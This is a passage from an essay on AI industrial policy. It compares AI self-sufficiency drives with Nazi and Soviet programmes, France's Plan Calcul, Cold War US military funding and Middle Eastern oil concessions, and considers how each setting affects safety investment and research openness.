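The first reason could apply to a democracy. A government that expects to lose the next war unless it has a certain number of AI chips will be tempted to order them and set a deadline. The second reason is less relevant to AI, because current programmes demand far less of the public. In Germany, consumption accounted for only 15 per cent of the growth in output between 1928 and 1937.

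Ownership mattered more for decisions that took years to bring benefits. Soviet managers typically stayed in a post for about three years and earned bonuses for quantity, so they had little reason to improve quality or start long research projects. German managers could acquire shares in their companies. Even so, the difference in productivity growth was moderate, at 2.5 per cent a year in Germany and 1.7 per cent in the Soviet Union. Precautions against rare accidents also bring benefits late, if at all, so private owners who expect to keep their companies may have somewhat more reason to take them than managers who expect to move on.

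The Nazi and Soviet regimes both punished people for their technical opinions. Engineers and industrialists were among the first defendants in Stalin's purge trials, in 1928 and 1930, and Temin thinks their real offence was using their expertise to question the planners. In 1939 the head of one of IG Farben's three divisions allegedly told visiting party officials that Hitler and Göring lacked the expertise to judge a technical matter. Someone denounced him to the Gestapo, which interrogated him at length and threatened him with prison. Colleagues who heard about this would have been more reluctant to tell an official that a process was not ready.

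Temin calls the Nazis socialists in practice, but Buchheim and Scherner's evidence that many firms declined state contracts is hard to reconcile with that description. Temin's comparison with the Soviet Union still shows that quotas, terror and priority for arms could exist without private firms or fascist ideology. It cannot separate the effects of dictatorship from those of preparing for war, because the Soviet Union was also a dictatorship preparing for war.

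### France's Plan Calcul

In 1964 the American company General Electric took over Bull, France's leading computer maker. The United States was also refusing to supply the large computers that France wanted for designing nuclear weapons. The White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 294* (1964) had made it American policy to oppose new national nuclear forces outside NATO's control. President Charles de Gaulle's government responded in 1966 with Plan Calcul, a programme to build a French computer industry.

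The government brought French computer makers together in a new company, the Compagnie Internationale pour l'Informatique (CII), and founded a public research institute, IRIA. Drawing on the programme's archives, Kuo (2022) shows in *Plan Calcul* that officials wanted to avoid an "arsenal system", in which the state funds an industry, directs it and buys its products, but ended up creating one. France had moved towards dirigisme as a democracy, without Göring's methods.

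Customers could often refuse French computers, but only if they had enough influence. Mounier-Kuhn, in *Staying with IBM, Shunning National Champions*, finds that the three largest commercial banks never acquired a machine from the French company CII and gave most of their data processing to the American company IBM. The government let air defence officers stay with IBM after they argued that changing their system would endanger national security, but it made civilian air traffic authorities switch to CII's incompatible computers. Regional universities accepted less powerful French machines, while the atomic energy authority insisted on the best available, whoever made them.

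The French air defence officers could oppose a national programme on technical grounds without fearing the secret police. People in Germany and the Soviet Union therefore probably feared voicing such objections because they lived under dictatorships, not because their countries were pursuing self-sufficiency. But the French government did not accept every objection, and civilian air traffic control also protects lives.

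CII had some success with small computers, and it and its successors sold nearly 8,000 of the Mitra 15, mostly in France, between 1971 and 1985. But CII did not free the nuclear programme from American suppliers. In 1975 Lodal and Sonnenfeldt, in *Memorandum From Jan Lodal of the National Security Council Staff*, told Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, that France had ordered an American CDC 7600 for designing nuclear weapons. They suggested asking the president to approve one such sale, but Kissinger rejected the idea. France had started its computer programme nine years earlier, partly because it had been refused this kind of computer, and it was still trying to buy one.

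The same year, as Time reported, France abandoned Plan Calcul and approved CII's merger with Honeywell Bull, the French subsidiary of another American company. The state then nationalised Bull in the 1980s. According to a government reply published by the Assemblée nationale, the state and France Telecom had put 13.5 billion francs into the company by the end of 1992. The government planned to add another 7 billion and said this would be the last time. This spending shows that a democracy can also find it hard to stop supporting a national champion, though it belongs to a later policy and is not part of what Plan Calcul cost.

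The programme was more open to American research than its aim might suggest. Russell and Schafer's *In the Shadow of ARPANET and Internet* describes a visit to the United States organised in 1969 by Maurice Allègre, the official in charge of French computing policy. At the University of California, the visitors found researchers preparing the first node of the ARPANET, the network from which the internet grew. Michel Elie, a CII engineer, went to work there that September. His reports helped persuade Allègre to start a French network, Cyclades, although most of its intended users were sceptical. The American military was paying for the Californian research while Washington withheld computers from French weapons designers, so the American government was restricting a particular use of computers rather than all contact with French engineers.

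Schafer and Thierry (2022) defend the broader policy in *French National Paths Within a Global Computing Market*. They argue that France lost projects and a long-term strategy when the state later withdrew from the industry. Cyclades is good evidence for their view of research, but it gives less support to the state's spending on computer manufacturers.

### American military money

The US military strongly influenced the computer industry during the Cold War, even though the United States was not trying to replace foreign computers. Glickman writes in *AI and Tech Industrial Policy* that until recently the federal government provided most of the funding for AI research. From 1962 the Pentagon's research agency, now called DARPA, turned AI from a few small projects into a large field by funding research whose results companies would not wait for.

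Some of this patience ended with the Vietnam War. In 1969 Congress temporarily barred the military from funding research without military applications, and in the mid-1970s DARPA's director put researchers under "tremendous pressure" to produce things that looked as if they would soon be useful. So a military funder can press for quick results without a dictatorship or a self-sufficiency drive.

The Pentagon's influence over chip makers also fell in the late 1970s, when civilians began buying far more chips than the military. This suggests one way self-sufficiency could strengthen a government's influence over AI developers. A developer that sells mainly to private customers can survive losing a ministry's business. If having to use domestic chips makes its services too expensive for those customers, it will need the ministry more.

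### The oil precedent

Many governments have no company like IG Farben to direct and must buy AI from abroad. In *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty*, Yew and colleagues compare these governments with twentieth-century states in the Middle East, where American and British companies obtained exclusive rights to oil land through agreements called concessions.

Aramco, then an American company, hired historians and political scientists to help present its Saudi business as an "Arabian-American Partnership" that would modernise the country. Nvidia also talks about partnership and national leadership when it sells "sovereign AI". In Iran, a British oil company responded to disputes over labour and profits by proposing formulas for calculating royalties. The government could negotiate over the formulas, but British control of the oil was much harder to challenge. Yew and colleagues see a parallel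 in American cloud companies' "sovereignty controls". These may let a customer keep its data in its own country, but the provider can still cut off the service, and American law may require the provider to hand over the data.

They are especially persuasive on technical knowledge. Foreign oil companies trained local staff mainly to operate particular machines and kept most engineering and research elsewhere, so oil-producing countries still needed foreign experts after they had nationalised the industry. Nvidia has trained more than 100,000 AI developers in India. Its NeMo tools for building models are open source, but using them in a commercial product requires a licence that starts at $4,500 per chip per year. Yew and colleagues would judge such training programmes partly by whether people learn skills they can use with other companies' products.

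The oil comparison explains the incentives of foreign sellers better than the fascist cases do. It also shows a limited kind of openness, in which a company teaches customers to use its technology but not to develop their own. And it suggests a safety risk. Oil companies and Iranian politicians joined in treating independent unions as a threat to national security, so workers who complained about conditions could look disloyal to the nation even when a foreign company employed them. But Iran and Saudi Arabia were monarchies that limited political freedom, so this does not show that the same would happen in a democracy.

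Yew and colleagues acknowledge that the oil companies were buying a country's resource, whereas AI companies are selling one. This matters if the relationship breaks down, because a state that nationalises an oil field still has the oil, while a state that seizes a foreign data centre gets chips that will soon be out of date and no right to the next model.

### Six differences from the 1930s

Courts, elections, a free press and unions should increase both safety investment and openness. The different aftermaths of the Gresford and Arsia explosions support this, at least for openness. These institutions also make it easier for a developer to refuse a demand. They do less to counter the attraction of public money, which made CII dependent on the French state without any threats. These institutions are stronger in some modern states than in others, and secrecy can weaken them anywhere, since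 a journalist cannot assess a safety test that the government has classified.

Developers can usually move staff and money abroad more easily than German firms could. This improves their bargaining position and makes research more open, because people take their knowledge with them. Mobility could help or harm safety, since a company might move to escape a reckless deadline or a sensible inspection. A company becomes much less mobile once it has built a large data centre with its own power supply, and export controls can restrict it further.

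AI is also improving much faster than rubber did. Buna S was still useful years after IG Farben chose it, so the company could concentrate on making it more cheaply. Brazil's protected computer makers, by contrast, had to match foreign machines that kept improving. *Measuring the Performance of a Protected Infant Industry* (Luzio and Greenstein, 1995) compared computer prices after adjusting for what each machine could do. The Brazilian industry improved rapidly, but foreign producers improved faster, and Brazil's best computers offered the value for money that had been available abroad three to five years earlier. Because of protection, Brazilian buyers lost benefits worth almost 20 per cent of what they spent on microcomputers.

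East Germany had a similar problem under a very different system. Marotz (2021) describes how the ruling party learned in 1977 that the country was up to nine years behind in microelectronics. The state spent billions on research and tried industrial espionage. In 1988 it presented a one-megabit memory chip that would have cost 100 times as much as its Western counterpart, which had already been in mass production for two years. Democratic France also failed to match the best American computers, so fascism is not needed to explain why protected producers fall behind.

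Because the AI frontier keeps moving, developers have more incentive to hurry and may invest less in safety. A company that spends three months on extra tests may find that its foreign rivals have released something better in the meantime. The moving frontier also makes access to foreign research more valuable, which gives a government reason to keep that access open even while it buys domestic products.

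Model weights are much easier to copy than a rubber factory. A second factory adds to the rubber supply even if its product is no better, but a second model of the same quality adds much less, because anyone with enough chips can run more copies of the first. Developers therefore have a stronger incentive to be first and could spend less time testing. Testing also matters more, because a hidden fault would be in every copy, including downloaded copies that the developer cannot recall. The effect of easy copying on openness depends on whether a government fears misuse more than it wants foreign users.

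AI accidents may also harm outsiders rather than the developer's own workers, which lowers the pressure to invest in safety. Democratic institutions help less when the victims live in another country, because they have no vote where the developer is based and newspapers there may take less interest in them. Employees would also report fewer incidents, because they might never see the harm. Governments could partly make up for this by letting foreign victims sue and by sharing incident reports.

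Finally, leading AI chips depend on suppliers in several countries, whereas German chemists could make rubber from domestic materials. A government pursuing AI self-sufficiency therefore has to keep dealing with at least some foreign suppliers, whose terms also affect its developers' incentives.

Those suppliers' governments could use their position to ask for safety measures. In 1975 American officials wanted to sell computers to the French weapons programme only if France signed a treaty limiting nuclear tests or cooperated on civil nuclear exports. Lodal and Sonnenfeldt doubted that France valued one computer enough to agree. A country that needs hundreds of thousands of AI chips might accept stricter conditions. But the earlier American refusal had helped to cause Plan Calcul, so a complete ban may encourage the buyer to become independent, which would end the supplier's influence. China's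 growing chip industry is already reducing this difference from the 1930s.

### Whether the fascist comparison misleads

A sceptic could argue that milder cases already explain most of what matters for AI. France and Brazil show how protected producers fall behind, Plan Calcul shows how a government becomes the main supporter of its own national champion, and the American military shows how a funder can shorten researchers' horizons. The rest of the fascist record is largely terror, forced labour and conquest, and including it could make an ordinary policy, such as a purchase guarantee for domestic chips, seem far more sinister than it is. The German and Italian programmes also ended in military defeat, so we cannot know whether either government would have abandoned its failures in peacetime. This is a good argument for a middle-sized democracy to study Plan Calcul first, though a country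 that relies on foreign AI companies will probably learn more from the history of oil.

But we can learn little from the milder cases about what happens when a government believes that the nation's survival depends on private firms. The French government wanted a national computer industry, yet it let banks and air defence officers stay with IBM. Soviet managers were under much greater pressure but had no companies of their own to protect. The American rubber programme involved private firms and urgency, but the government paid for the plants, and the emergency ended with the war. For Germany, we have six years of prewar evidence about companies that still had owners, rivals and long-term plans. Their records show how guaranteed profits, material permits and favoured competitors together meant that the state seldom needed to give a direct order.

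French officials could make exceptions because IBM's computers were available and good enough for air defence, so they did not have to force CII to produce something it could not yet make. If foreign governments had blocked those computers too, officials would have had to accept weaker defences or press CII much harder. An AI developer would be in a similar position if its government urgently wanted a military model and could not buy one abroad. The German evidence becomes more relevant as export controls close off foreign supplies, even for a government that has nothing else in common with fascism.
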